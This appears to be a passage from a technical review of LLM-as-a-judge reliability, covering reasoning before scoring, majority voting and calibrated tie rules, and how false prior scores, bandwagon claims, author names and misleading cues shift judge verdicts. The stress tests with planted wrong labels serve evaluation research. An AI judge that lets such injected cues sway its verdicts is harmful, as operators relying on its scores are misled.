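Wang and colleagues compared both readings, with and without a short explanation before the score. The test pairs came from RewardBench and from the MT-Bench comparisons on which human raters were unanimous. The judges scored answers one at a time or two in the same reply. When software used the mean, judges that gave no explanation were more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons, which covered four judges, two scoring formats and five sets of questions.

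A small example on a scale from 1 to 5 shows how reasoning can do harm here. Suppose one answer is slightly better than another, and a judge that gives no reasons assigns these probabilities:

| | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Printed score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Worse answer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.8 |

The printed scores are tied, but the means favour the better answer. Now suppose the judge writes a rationale first. It describes each answer as sound with one small weakness, which makes a 4 almost certain. The probabilities become 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 for both answers, and both means are 4.0. The judge's uncertainty contained information about which answer was better, and most of that information disappeared once the judge committed to one line of reasoning.

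A judge that samples its rationales can also rank the answers in the wrong order. Suppose each rationale leads to only one score, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 occur with the probabilities in the table. With one rationale per answer, the better answer would win 45% of the time, tie 42% of the time and lose 13% of the time. Averaging the scores from many rationales would recover the means of 4.2 and 3.8, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

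Their measurements fit this account. When GPT-4o scored single answers from RewardBench, the standard deviation of its score distribution averaged about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one. Without explanations, its printed scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the preferred answer had the higher probability-weighted mean score in 72% of those ties.

How much accuracy a judge loses by explaining first depends heavily on the judge. When scores were read as means, dropping the explanation raised Llama 3.1 8B's RewardBench accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3%, but GPT-4o's only from 87.4% to 88.0%. With printed scores, GPT-4o was about a point more accurate when it explained itself first. The count of 30 out of 40 is therefore weak evidence about whether a strong judge should reason when its operator sees only the printed number.

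#### Choosing between two answers

When the judge only had to name the better answer, reasoning helped all three small models. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 68.6% to 74.2% on RewardBench, again using the probabilities. Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained specifically for judging, improved from 33.4% to 75.4% on MT-Bench. Guessing would score well above 33.4%, so I suspect the prompt without reasoning had some other problem with this model. GPT-4o did slightly better without reasoning on RewardBench and slightly better with it on MT-Bench.

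Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers is harder for a small model than scoring one, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of spread in its judgments. They also found that reasoning made severe position bias more common. This is plausible because reasoning can make a judge nearly certain that the first answer is better, then just as certain about the other answer when the order is swapped.

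Feng and colleagues studied this kind of instability with SAGE, a benchmark of 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, and a pair counts as unstable unless the judge prefers the same answer both times or declares a tie both times. In the easy set, the answers to each question come from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the differences are smaller.

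With the usual SAGE prompt, judges explain their answer before giving a verdict. When they were told to give only the verdict, the average share of unstable pairs across the 13 judges rose from 14.7% to 16.6% on the easy set and from 41.3% to 43.6% on the hard set. The effect varied widely between judges. On the hard set, removing the explanation raised Qwen3-30B's share of unstable pairs from 41% to 65% but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 47% to 35%.

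The researchers attribute the split on hard pairs to model strength, saying that weaker judges need the explanation while some stronger ones do as well or better without it. This pattern holds only loosely. GPT-4o-mini, one of the least stable judges, became steadier without explanations on both sets, and GPT-5-Chat became slightly less steady on both.

SAGE's instability measure combines position bias with random variation between runs, so it doesn't measure repeatability alone. Random variation is probably the smaller part, because raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 hardly changed the share of unstable pairs for two Qwen models.

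#### Repeated yes-or-no checks

Haldar and Hockenmaier measured the repeatability of LLM judges' labels with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does. Their judges used the same prompt to label each of about 5,200 summaries three times as consistent or inconsistent with the source article.

Telling the judges to think step by step made almost no difference. Alpha fell from 0.326 to 0.322 for Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.628 to 0.613 for a smaller model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and from 0.788 to 0.780 for Qwen3-32B. The accuracy of the majority of the three verdicts fell by less than a point for each judge.

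DeepSeek's and Qwen's models already reason by default, so for them the experiment tested only whether a redundant instruction helps. Llama doesn't reason by default, so its lack of improvement is more informative. But its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries) was only 61%, where guessing would give 50%, so it may not have had much useful reasoning to write down.

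#### Thinking switched on and off

Jayarao and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of judging with and without reasoning, because they kept the model and prompt the same and switched the thinking mode on or off. The sampling settings also differed slightly, with a temperature of 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without it. The judge saw each RewardBench pair in both orders.

Thinking raised the 4B model's accuracy from 95.1% to 96.1% on ordinary chat questions, where there was little room to improve, and from 60.1% to 78.8% on deliberately difficult ones. It used about 1.8 times as much computation overall, whereas adding seven solved examples to the prompt used about eight times as much and brought less than half the improvement. The 0.6B model was too weak for the task and stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety questions with or without thinking.

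The team then tested the 4B model with misleading cues on a sample of 1,000 items. The cues are modelled on CALM's and include the claimed majority of 90%, which the team calls bandwagon bias. The table shows consistency, presumably the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same when the cue appeared.

| Cue | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Claimed majority | 86.6 | 91.8 |
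| Name of the author, such as ChatGPT or "Human Expert" | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Social group of one assistant | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Irrelevant story about one assistant's volunteer work | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

Thinking raised average consistency for every cue, including by 5.2 points for the claimed majority. Most of that gain may come from verdicts being steadier in general rather than from resistance to misleading claims. Thinking also raised consistency by 4.6 points for the irrelevant story, which is the closest thing to an uninformative label. The researchers do not report how often verdicts changed on plain repetition, so readers cannot calculate how many more changes occurred with the cues.

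With thinking off, the claimed majority changed 2.6 more verdicts per 100 than the story did. With thinking on, it changed 2.0 more. On the difficult chat questions, the difference was 4.9 without thinking and 4.7 with it. So thinking made the judge less erratic but hardly less responsive to the claimed majority. For author names on the difficult chat questions, consistency fell from 85.7% to 83.7% with thinking on.

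### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when the tasks match. Wang and colleagues and Jayarao and colleagues both had small models choose between answers to RewardBench's reasoning problems, and reasoning helped a lot in both cases. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 55.8% to 75.6% when only its printed choice was counted, similar to the 19-point gain for Qwen 3 4B. Reasoning was most clearly harmful when small judges gave scores and software used the mean.

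Reasoning can add information to a verdict as well as remove it. In the example with scores from 1 to 5, suppose reasoning through the worse answer had revealed a calculation error. Its most likely score might then drop from 4 to 2, and the other answer would win on both the printed score and the mean. Answers in mathematics and code often contain such errors. There is usually less to discover about whether a summary flows well, so reasoning is more likely to remove more information, by narrowing the spread of scores, than it adds.

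A stronger model may find such an error without writing out its reasoning. GPT-4o chose the right answer on about 91% of the reasoning problems with or without an explanation. This would also explain why reasoning helps small judges most in comparisons, provided they are capable enough to reason usefully.

The experiments also differ in how much reasoning they added or removed. Wang and colleagues asked ordinary models for a short explanation, while Qwen 3's thinking mode produces the longer reasoning it was trained to write. In SAGE, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro probably still reasoned before replying when told to give only the verdict, so the experiment may have removed only their visible explanation.

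All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer models cannot run without reasoning. If reasoning is optional, an operator who uses scores and can see their probabilities should try the probability-weighted mean without reasoning before asking for rationales. If a model always reasons, the probabilities at the final score reflect only the rationale it has just written, so the operator needs several samples to recover the wider spread of scores.

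## Sampling several verdicts and voting

To get a steadier verdict, an operator can ask the judge several times and count its answers. In their 2023 work on position bias, Wang, Li and colleagues sampled the judge repeatedly, had it reason before giving a verdict, and also swapped the positions of the responses being compared.

### The procedure

For a judge that chooses between replies A and B, the steps are as follows.

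1. Write a prompt that puts the reasoning before the verdict, and set the temperature above zero.
2. Send the prompt n times, each time in a new conversation.
3. Swap the two replies in half of the calls.
4. Extract the verdict from each output. In the swapped calls, a vote for the first reply is a vote for B.
5. Count outputs without a readable verdict separately, and decide beforehand whether to replace them.
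6. Combine the verdicts, and store the full count as well as the winner.

Each verdict needs a separate conversation because a judge that can see its earlier verdicts tends to repeat them, and ten such verdicts contain less information than ten independent ones.

The temperature has to be high enough for the rationales to differ. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues at Google (2025) tested temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 with their own method of combining votes. The lowest settings did slightly worse on most tasks, presumably because near-identical rationales add little. The differences were small, so any moderate setting will probably work.

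Swapping the order of the candidates matters because voting with a fixed order preserves any preference for one position. Dadkhahi and colleagues collected 12 votes on each pair of English-to-German translations, scoring an error of 1 for confusing a tie with a preference and 2 for choosing the wrong translation. The average error was 0.58 when all 12 votes used the same order, regardless of which one, and 0.55 when six votes used each order. For Chinese-to-English translations, the improvement was under 0.01.

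Taking the same number of samples in each order makes n even, so the vote can tie. The safest rule is to report the tie or draw another pair of samples. Software that breaks ties by choosing the first option reintroduces position bias.

### Majority or mean

Counting votes suits preferences and categories, but for scores it discards information that a mean keeps. In the earlier example with scores from 1 to 5, the most common score and the median will both be 4 for each answer however many scores an operator collects, while the means approach 4.2 and 3.8. With 20 scores per answer, the difference of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.19, so the better answer would have the higher mean roughly 98% of the time. G-EVAL (Liu et al.) similarly used 20 scores, drawn from GPT-4 at temperature 1, to estimate a weighted mean.

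### Gains in accuracy and stability

Haldar and Hockenmaier had their judges label summaries as consistent or inconsistent with an article, and compared three methods: one run, a majority vote over three runs, and one run without random sampling. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. The last column is a calculation of what three votes would achieve if the judge were equally likely to be right on every summary.

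| Judge | No sampling | One run, average | Majority of three | Three votes with evenly spread errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.4 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 63.5 |
| Model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 69.3 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.2 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 89.0 |

Voting helped all three judges, and for the two reasoning models the majority verdict was more accurate than the best of the three runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off sampling hurts accuracy. The loss is 1.4 to 3 points compared with the majority verdict, but it is no larger than the ordinary variation between runs when compared with a single run, so the single-run comparison is weak evidence.

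The gains are well below those in the last column, especially for Qwen, the most repeatable judge. It gained 1.2 points, compared with the 9.6 possible if its errors were evenly spread. Qwen makes most of its mistakes on the same summaries each time, and voting cannot remove those.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how quickly the majority verdict stabilizes with repeated sampling. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared a pair of good responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from that question's majority verdict. Position bias may have caused some of these differences, because the response order varied between calls.

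Yagubyan then drew smaller samples from the 50 verdicts and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time, three votes about 90%, and 11 votes 95%. These averages combine two groups of questions. On 14 questions, the judges nearly always repeated their verdicts, and three votes were enough to reach 95%. The other 15 questions needed 15 votes to reach 90%, and did not reach 95% even with 50.

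The study has no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so these figures measure only how fast voting converges on the judge's usual verdict. A judge that always chose the longer response would reach its usual verdict with one sample, whether or not it was correct.

Setting the temperature to zero is a cheaper way to make a judge more consistent, but it doesn't guarantee identical verdicts. It reduced the average share of minority verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but GPT-4.1-mini still split evenly on one question. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the provider's computing system, where rounding and request batching can change a result.

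A steady majority can also depend on the wording of the prompt. When Yagubyan reworded the judging prompt without changing its meaning and took 20 votes with each version, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those cases were probably too close for 20 votes to settle. Still, an operator who takes all the votes with one wording will not find out how much the wording matters.

### How many votes to buy

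The cost of the judge's output grows in proportion to the number of votes, but each additional vote improves the result less than the one before. Dadkhahi and colleagues found little improvement beyond about 12 samples on most tasks. Yagubyan recommends at least 10, and up to 50 for decisions such as whether to release a model.

An operator can save money by drawing more votes only when the first few disagree. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested such a rule on two small models answering graduate-level science questions. The rule accepted an answer if at least 75% of the first eight samples agreed on it, and otherwise took a vote of 64. Accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of always using 64 samples, while the average number used was 40 for one model and 46 for the other.

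This saving comes without a guarantee that the early leader would have won. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a stopping rule that provides this guarantee with a 5% risk of error, but the rule needs at least 53 samples.

Voting is often a poor use of money when the goal is an average over many items, such as how often system A beats system B. Suppose the verdicts split evenly overall, and their variance of 0.25 comes from differences between items (0.16) and chance variation on the same item (0.09). With 1,000 calls, judging 1,000 items once each gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, while judging 100 items ten times each gives 4.1 points. Voting is more useful when each verdict has its own consequences, as when a compliance judge blocks a message.

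### Ties and narrow majorities

Allowing the judge to declare a tie can reduce position bias. Dadkhahi and colleagues took 336 pairs of translations that human raters considered equal and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each pair in both orders. Without a tie option, it chose the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times. With the option, it chose the first 220 times and the second 199 times, and declared 253 ties. But the tie rate depends heavily on the prompt. Three versions of the instructions produced rates of 12%, 21% and 38% from the same model on the same pairs.

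A plain majority vote also treats 5 votes to 4 the same as 9 to 0. The Google method uses the margin, along with the number of tie votes, to decide whether to name a winner. For a votes for A, b for B and c for a tie, out of n in total, it computes:

- margin: s = ½ log((a + 1) / (b + 1))
- tie evidence: t = log((c + 1) / (n + 1))

It then gives verdict A a weight of exp(βs), B a weight of exp(−βs) and a tie a weight of exp(η + γt), and divides each weight by the sum of all three to get probabilities. The method returns the verdict with the lowest expected error, using the same penalties of 1 and 2 as above. The numbers β, η and γ come from a set of items that humans have judged.

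Suppose β is 1 and the weight for a tie is fixed at 1. A vote of 5 to 4 for A gives probabilities of about 0.36 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.33 for a tie. Choosing A has an expected error of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for declaring a tie, so the method declares a tie. A vote of 9 to 0 for A gives it a probability of 0.71, so A wins.

The team tested the method on pairs from RewardBench 2, a benchmark with six types of task. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

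| Task | Plain vote, 4 samples | Plain vote, 12 samples | Calibrated, 4 samples | Calibrated, 12 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 45.0 | 42.4 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| Focus | 62.9 | 62.6 | 68.5 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics | 65.8 | 63.5 | 70.9 | 72.3 |
| Precise instructions | 55.6 | 53.0 | 57.2 | 60.5 |
| Safety | 65.0 | 63.0 | 69.1 | 72.3 |
| Ties | 84.4 | 84.2 | 90.5 | 91.8 |

With a plain vote, tripling the number of samples made the judge slightly less accurate on every task. On the two translation tasks it improved accuracy by about 2.5 points.

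Ties explain much of the calibrated method's advantage. About half of the pairs in most of these tasks count as ties because Dadkhahi and colleagues formed them from two accepted or two rejected responses. On the factuality task, the plain vote identified 8% of the ties, while the calibrated method identified 75%. But when one response was better, the plain vote chose it about 80% of the time and the calibrated method only about a third of the time, usually because it declared a tie instead. The calibrated method is therefore better suited to avoiding false winners than to picking the better response.

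Twenty human judgments were enough for the method to beat the plain vote on the two tasks the team examined most closely, and the benefit levelled off after 60 to 80. However, the formula treats A and B symmetrically, so it can turn a majority into a tie but never reverse it. If a false label gives the wrong reply most of the votes, the method can at best produce a tie.

### Where a vote converges

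Suppose a judge has two possible verdicts and returns the correct one with probability p each time. If the votes are independent and n is odd, the chance that the majority is correct is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n votes are correct. As n grows, P(n) approaches 1 if p is above one half, approaches 0 if p is below one half, and stays at one half if p is exactly one half.

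With more than two possible verdicts, a large vote will return the correct one if it is more likely than each wrong verdict, even if its probability is below half. Mouzouni proves this for any system that gives random answers, and the proof also applies to a judge. Suppose a compliance judge, given a prohibited message, returns "shaft" (the correct category) 40% of the time, "compliant" 35% and "drifting" 25%. A large vote will return "shaft". If an earlier "compliant" label changes the shares to 35%, 45% and 20%, a large vote will let the message through, even though the correct verdict's share fell by only five points.

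The proof also bounds the error of a finite vote. When p is above one half, the chance that a majority of n votes is wrong is at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²). For p = 0.7, this guarantees an error of at most 1% with 58 votes, though the exact formula shows that 31 are enough.

Both calculations assume independent votes. If the votes have correlation ρ, then n of them are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, as Mouzouni notes. With ρ = 0.1, 11 votes are worth about 5.5 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than 10. Votes can become correlated when a provider updates the model partway through the run.

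Because every call contains the wrong label, every call has the same reduced chance of a correct verdict, even if the calls are independent. Using different prompts, such as ones with different sets of solved examples, or different models might change that chance, but resending the same prompt to the same model will not.

### Two cases with a wrong label

Suppose a wrong label lowers the chance of a correct verdict by 30 percentage points on each of two items, from 0.9 to 0.6 on the first and from 0.7 to 0.4 on the second. The table shows the chance that the majority verdict is correct.

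| Votes | First item, blind | First item, labelled | Gap | Second item, blind | Second item, labelled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 51 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

On the first item, the judge still favours the correct verdict after reading the label, so a large enough vote removes nearly all of the damage. With only three votes, though, the gap between the blind judge and the labelled judge is slightly wider than with one, because the first few votes help the blind judge more.

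On the second item, the label lowers the probability of a correct verdict to below one half. Taking the majority of eleven verdicts raises accuracy to 0.92 when the judge doesn't see the label, but lowers it to 0.25 when it does, so voting more than doubles the label's effect.

The operator can't tell the two situations apart by checking whether repeated votes agree. With 11 votes, the labelled judge is right 75% of the time on the first item and wrong 75% of the time on the second. If the operator repeats the whole vote, the chance of getting the same result is 0.75² + 0.25², or about 0.63, for both items. With single verdicts the chance is 0.52 for both, so voting raises repeatability equally whether it corrects the label's effect or reinforces it.

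A real workload contains items of both kinds. If half resemble the first and half the second, a single verdict is right 80% of the time without the label and 50% of the time with it. Voting over eleven verdicts raises accuracy without the label to 96%, but accuracy with the label stays at 50%. An operator who validated voting on clean items would see a 16-point improvement, which would disappear once the wrong labels appeared.

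For this reason, the paired test should use majority votes with the same n in both conditions and also record the vote shares. On the first item, 51 votes would usually return the correct verdict with and without the label, so the label would seem to have no effect. The drop from about 46 correct votes to about 31 would reveal its influence, and the same drop might change the verdict on a harder item.

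### Evidence that judges repeat their errors

How much voting helps depends on whether a judge's errors are scattered or recur on the same items. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) measured this for models judging their own solutions. Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B each wrote 128 solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and puzzles. Each model then repeatedly scored its own solutions in random groups of four, and the scores were averaged.

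For each pair of a correct and an incorrect solution, let p now stand for the chance that the incorrect one receives an average score at least as high as the correct one. Buvanesh and colleagues split this chance of error into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If p is 0.1, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09. If p is 0.9, the squared bias rises to 0.81, but the variance is still 0.09. The variance therefore measures how much the ranking changes between samples, whether it is usually right or wrong.

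The error on the second item in the table above splits the same way. With the label in place, a single verdict is wrong with probability 0.6, the sum of 0.36 squared bias and 0.24 variance. Voting over eleven verdicts reduces the variance to 0.19 but raises the squared bias to 0.57.

In the experiment, averaging at first reduced both squared bias and variance. Squared bias can fall because averaging separates two solutions whose scores overlap, as long as the correct one has the higher mean. When the incorrect solution has the higher mean, more scores make the wrong order more certain. Between 10 and 20 rounds of scoring, variance fell by 19% to 28%, while squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, squared bias made up 66% to 87% of the remaining error. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that it would make up 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds. That estimate assumes the fitted curve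 continues beyond the data, but even the measured range leaves little error for further sampling to remove.

A judge can repeat the same error on nearly every sample, as happened with one competition problem. The task was to find the smallest product of three positive numbers that satisfy certain equations. One solution relied on the faulty assumption that all three were greater than 1, and so missed the smaller answer. When the judge rated this solution alone, it gave a 10 on 19 of 20 attempts, so averaging more of these ratings would have confirmed the mistake. When it rated the solution in random groups with three others, it gave a 1 or a 2 on 17 of 20 attempts. In the group that the paper quotes, the judge compared two conflicting final answers and found the faulty assumption.

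More capable models also retain some of this error. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among eight of its own attempts at command-line tasks, its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below the share of tasks on which at least one attempt had succeeded.

None of the prompts in that study contained a wrong label. The persistent errors came from the judges' own weaknesses, and a wrong label shared by every sample would add to them.

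### Evidence from models that answer questions

The remaining experiments test models that answer questions rather than judge answers. Despite its title, *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tests GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial exam and calculation questions. The models also answered versions altered in up to ten ways, such as rewording the question, reordering its options or translating it, with three versions for each kind of alteration. Consistency here mostly means agreement between the original question and the three versions of one kind, which is a harder test than repeating the same prompt.

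Each of the 23,170 observations covers one question and one kind of alteration. Of these, 2,014 had a wrong answer, and 60% of the wrong answers had a consistency of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 78% of these high-consistency cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to all three altered versions. An operator who trusted consistent answers would therefore accept most of the errors.

Consistency is still useful, because almost 90% of all observations were above the same threshold. Based on the published counts, about 6% of the consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the inconsistent ones. Inconsistent answers are therefore worth checking, and so are consistent ones when a 6% error rate is too high.

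On questions that are hard for a model, voting can lower the chance of a correct answer on most questions while raising average accuracy. Bahuguna drew 64 answers from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B to each of the 198 graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond. A vote among 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Yet average accuracy rose from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama.

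These results are compatible if voting causes small losses on some questions and large gains on others. For example, a model might answer six of ten questions correctly 10% of the time, giving some wrong answer more often, and the other four correctly 70% of the time. A single answer is then right 34% of the time on average. A vote over very many answers always fails on the first six questions and always succeeds on the other four, so overall accuracy rises to 40% even though it falls on six of the ten questions.

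Both models are small and old, and guessing among four options would already give 25%. A current judge will be this unreliable on far fewer items. But operators probably most want a second opinion on close items, where a label that shifts the verdict only slightly can change which side wins.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MONICA*, come closest to testing a vote against a wrong label. They gave three small reasoning models multiple-choice questions along with a cue pointing to a wrong option. In one version, the user suggested the wrong answer, for example by saying that the answer must be C. In the others, the wrong answer was presented as leaked metadata, as information from unauthorized access, or through a function for validating answers. They used a majority vote of five as one of the baselines for their own method, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it reasons.

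The team also reports accuracy without any protection for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, when the prompt contains the misleading cue.

| Source of the wrong answer | No protection | Vote of five | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 38.1 | 42.0 | +3.8 |
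| Unauthorized access | 31.2 | 34.1 | +2.9 |
| Validation function | 46.3 | 44.5 | −1.8 |
| Leaked metadata | 41.6 | 35.5 | −6.2 |

Voting helped against two kinds of cue and hurt against the other two. Both results are consistent with the arithmetic of voting, though some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. The comparison also didn't include a vote on the same questions without the cue, so we can't tell whether voting reduced the cue's effect or changed accuracy in general. A direct test for judges would need to compare a single verdict with a vote, both with and without the false label.

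## Whether reasoning reduces the pull of a label the judge should ignore

Voting leaves a wrong label in every sample, so protection has to come from how the judge reaches each verdict. Discussing a text before grading it could help, because the judge can then draw more on the text's own merits when it picks a score. But the judge also has more chances to mention the label, and those comments can influence the score.

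Kapetanovic and colleagues tested which effect is stronger by running judges with and without a request to reason, and with and without a label. They did this once with earlier scores as the labels and again with earlier categories. Tapwal and colleagues ran a similar test with author labels.

### An earlier score

Kapetanovic and colleagues first measured how strongly an earlier score affects unprotected judges. GPT-5.2 wrote one answer to each of 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The researchers wanted competent but unexceptional answers, so they replaced any that were uniformly excellent or poor. Eight judges scored the answers from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance.

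Each judge saw every answer blind, then with a notice that it was a revision, then with a block that also gave an attempt number and a "prior score". The prior score was random, so it carried no information about the answer, although the judge could not know that. It was always below 4 because accepted answers don't come back for another review in the workflow the team was imitating. The table compares the full block with the blind condition.

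| Judge | Shift in mean score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
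| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, two of them only barely. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, and its score still dropped by about a quarter of a point. The experiment has no matching model without reasoning, so it doesn't show whether R1's reasoning made the drop smaller.

A mildly wrong earlier score can sometimes do as much harm as a badly wrong one. On one creative-writing answer, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 blind, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with the full block. The probability that its score began with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to 100%, and was nearly the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The team chose this answer because the effect on it was large, so it is not typical.

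The researchers tested remedies with GPT-4.1 at temperature zero on a single summary about relativity. In one prompt, they told the judge to analyse the answer step by step, assess each criterion separately with evidence, and base the score only on that analysis. In another, they told it to ignore earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. With each prompt, the judge scored the summary 100 times blind and 100 times with each of four earlier scores, from 1.0 to 3.9.

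| Prompt | Blind mean | Labelled mean | Shift | 95% interval | Change per extra point in the earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | −0.46 to −0.40 | +0.27 |
| Chain-of-thought | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | −0.70 to −0.57 | +0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.48 to −0.44 | −0.01 |

Asking for reasoning made the drop almost 50% larger. In the labelled runs, the plain and reasoning prompts produced nearly identical scores, so the difference comes from the blind runs, where the judge saw no earlier score. Reasoning raised the scores in those runs, and showing the earlier score cancelled that increase.

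The judge also followed the number more closely when the prompt asked for reasoning. The warning stopped the judge from following the number, so a summary with an earlier score of 1.0 got about the same grade as one with 3.9. But that grade was still almost half a point below the blind grade. An operator who tested the warning only by varying the earlier score would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

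The intervals for the plain and reasoning prompts don't overlap, so chance variation between calls is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the team calculated these intervals by resampling calls about one summary, so they don't show how the prompts would compare on another text or with another judge.

The judge also may not have reasoned before it scored. The system prompt asked for a structured reply, and the paper lists the reply's fields in the order score, accept, rationale and flags. If GPT-4.1 filled them in that order, it chose the score before writing any analysis, despite the added instruction. The average reply grew by only 51 tokens (words or word fragments), which is short for a separate discussion of each criterion. The experiment may therefore show the effect of asking for reasoning more than the effect of reasoning before scoring.

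### The compliance messages

The compliance experiment at Infobip was a broader test on 441 real messages. It again used GPT-4.1 as the judge and the same three kinds of prompt. The table shows the results for the 219 messages that the earlier classifier got right, with and without a random false label.

| Prompt | Accuracy, blind | Accuracy, labelled | Change in points (95% interval) | Correct verdicts that became the false label |
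|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.3% | 68.5% | −7.8 (−12.3 to −3.2) | 17 of 167 (10.2%) |
| Chain-of-thought | 68.0% | 62.6% | −5.5 (−10.5 to −0.5) | 20 of 149 (13.4%) |
| Warning | 74.4% | 74.4% | 0.0 (−5.0 to 4.6) | 7 of 163 (4.3%) |

Reasoning slightly reduced the harm when measured by lost accuracy, but slightly increased it when measured by the share of correct verdicts that changed to the false label. Neither difference is reliable. Kapetanovic and colleagues estimate that the judge lost 2.3 points less accuracy with reasoning, with an interval from 4.1 points more to 8.2 points less. Since the plain judge lost 7.8 points, reasoning might have prevented all of the loss or increased it by about half. The intervals for the share of correct verdicts that changed to the false label also overlap. The paper gives 6% to 15% for the plain prompt, and a rough calculation gives 8% to 19% with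 reasoning.

The two measures can disagree because some verdicts changed from wrong to right when the false label appeared. With reasoning, the judge classified 149 messages correctly in the blind run. Twenty of those verdicts switched to the false label, leaving at most 129 correct, but the labelled run had 137 correct verdicts, so at least eight others must have changed from wrong to right. With the warning, seven correct verdicts switched to the false label but accuracy stayed the same, so at least seven wrong verdicts must have become correct.

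There is no obvious way a false label could make a verdict correct, so some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs. The paper reports no second blind run, so readers cannot tell how many of the 17, 20 and 7 harmful changes would have occurred without the label.

The change in accuracy was 7.8 points more favourable with the warning than with the plain prompt (interval 1.8 to 13.7). This doesn't establish that a warning works better than reasoning, because the team did not report a direct comparison and the interval for reasoning is wide enough to include a similar benefit.

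For these messages, the larger problem with reasoning was its effect when there was no label. It lowered the judge's blind accuracy by 8.2 points, slightly more than the false label cost the plain judge. On the 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong, reasoning had the opposite effect:

| Prompt | Errors corrected, blind | Errors corrected with the wrong label | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
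| Plain | 48 (21.6%) | 25 (11.3%) | −10.4 |
| Chain-of-thought | 82 (36.9%) | 50 (22.5%) | −14.4 |
| Warning | 66 (29.7%) | 50 (22.5%) | −7.2 |

Reasoning helped the judge correct more errors both with and without the label, but the label still lowered its correction rate by 14 points. With the label in the prompt, the reasoning judge corrected about as many errors as the plain judge did without it. Removing the label and keeping the reasoning would have helped much more. The revision notice alone made almost no difference, and the plain judge corrected 23.0% of the errors with it.

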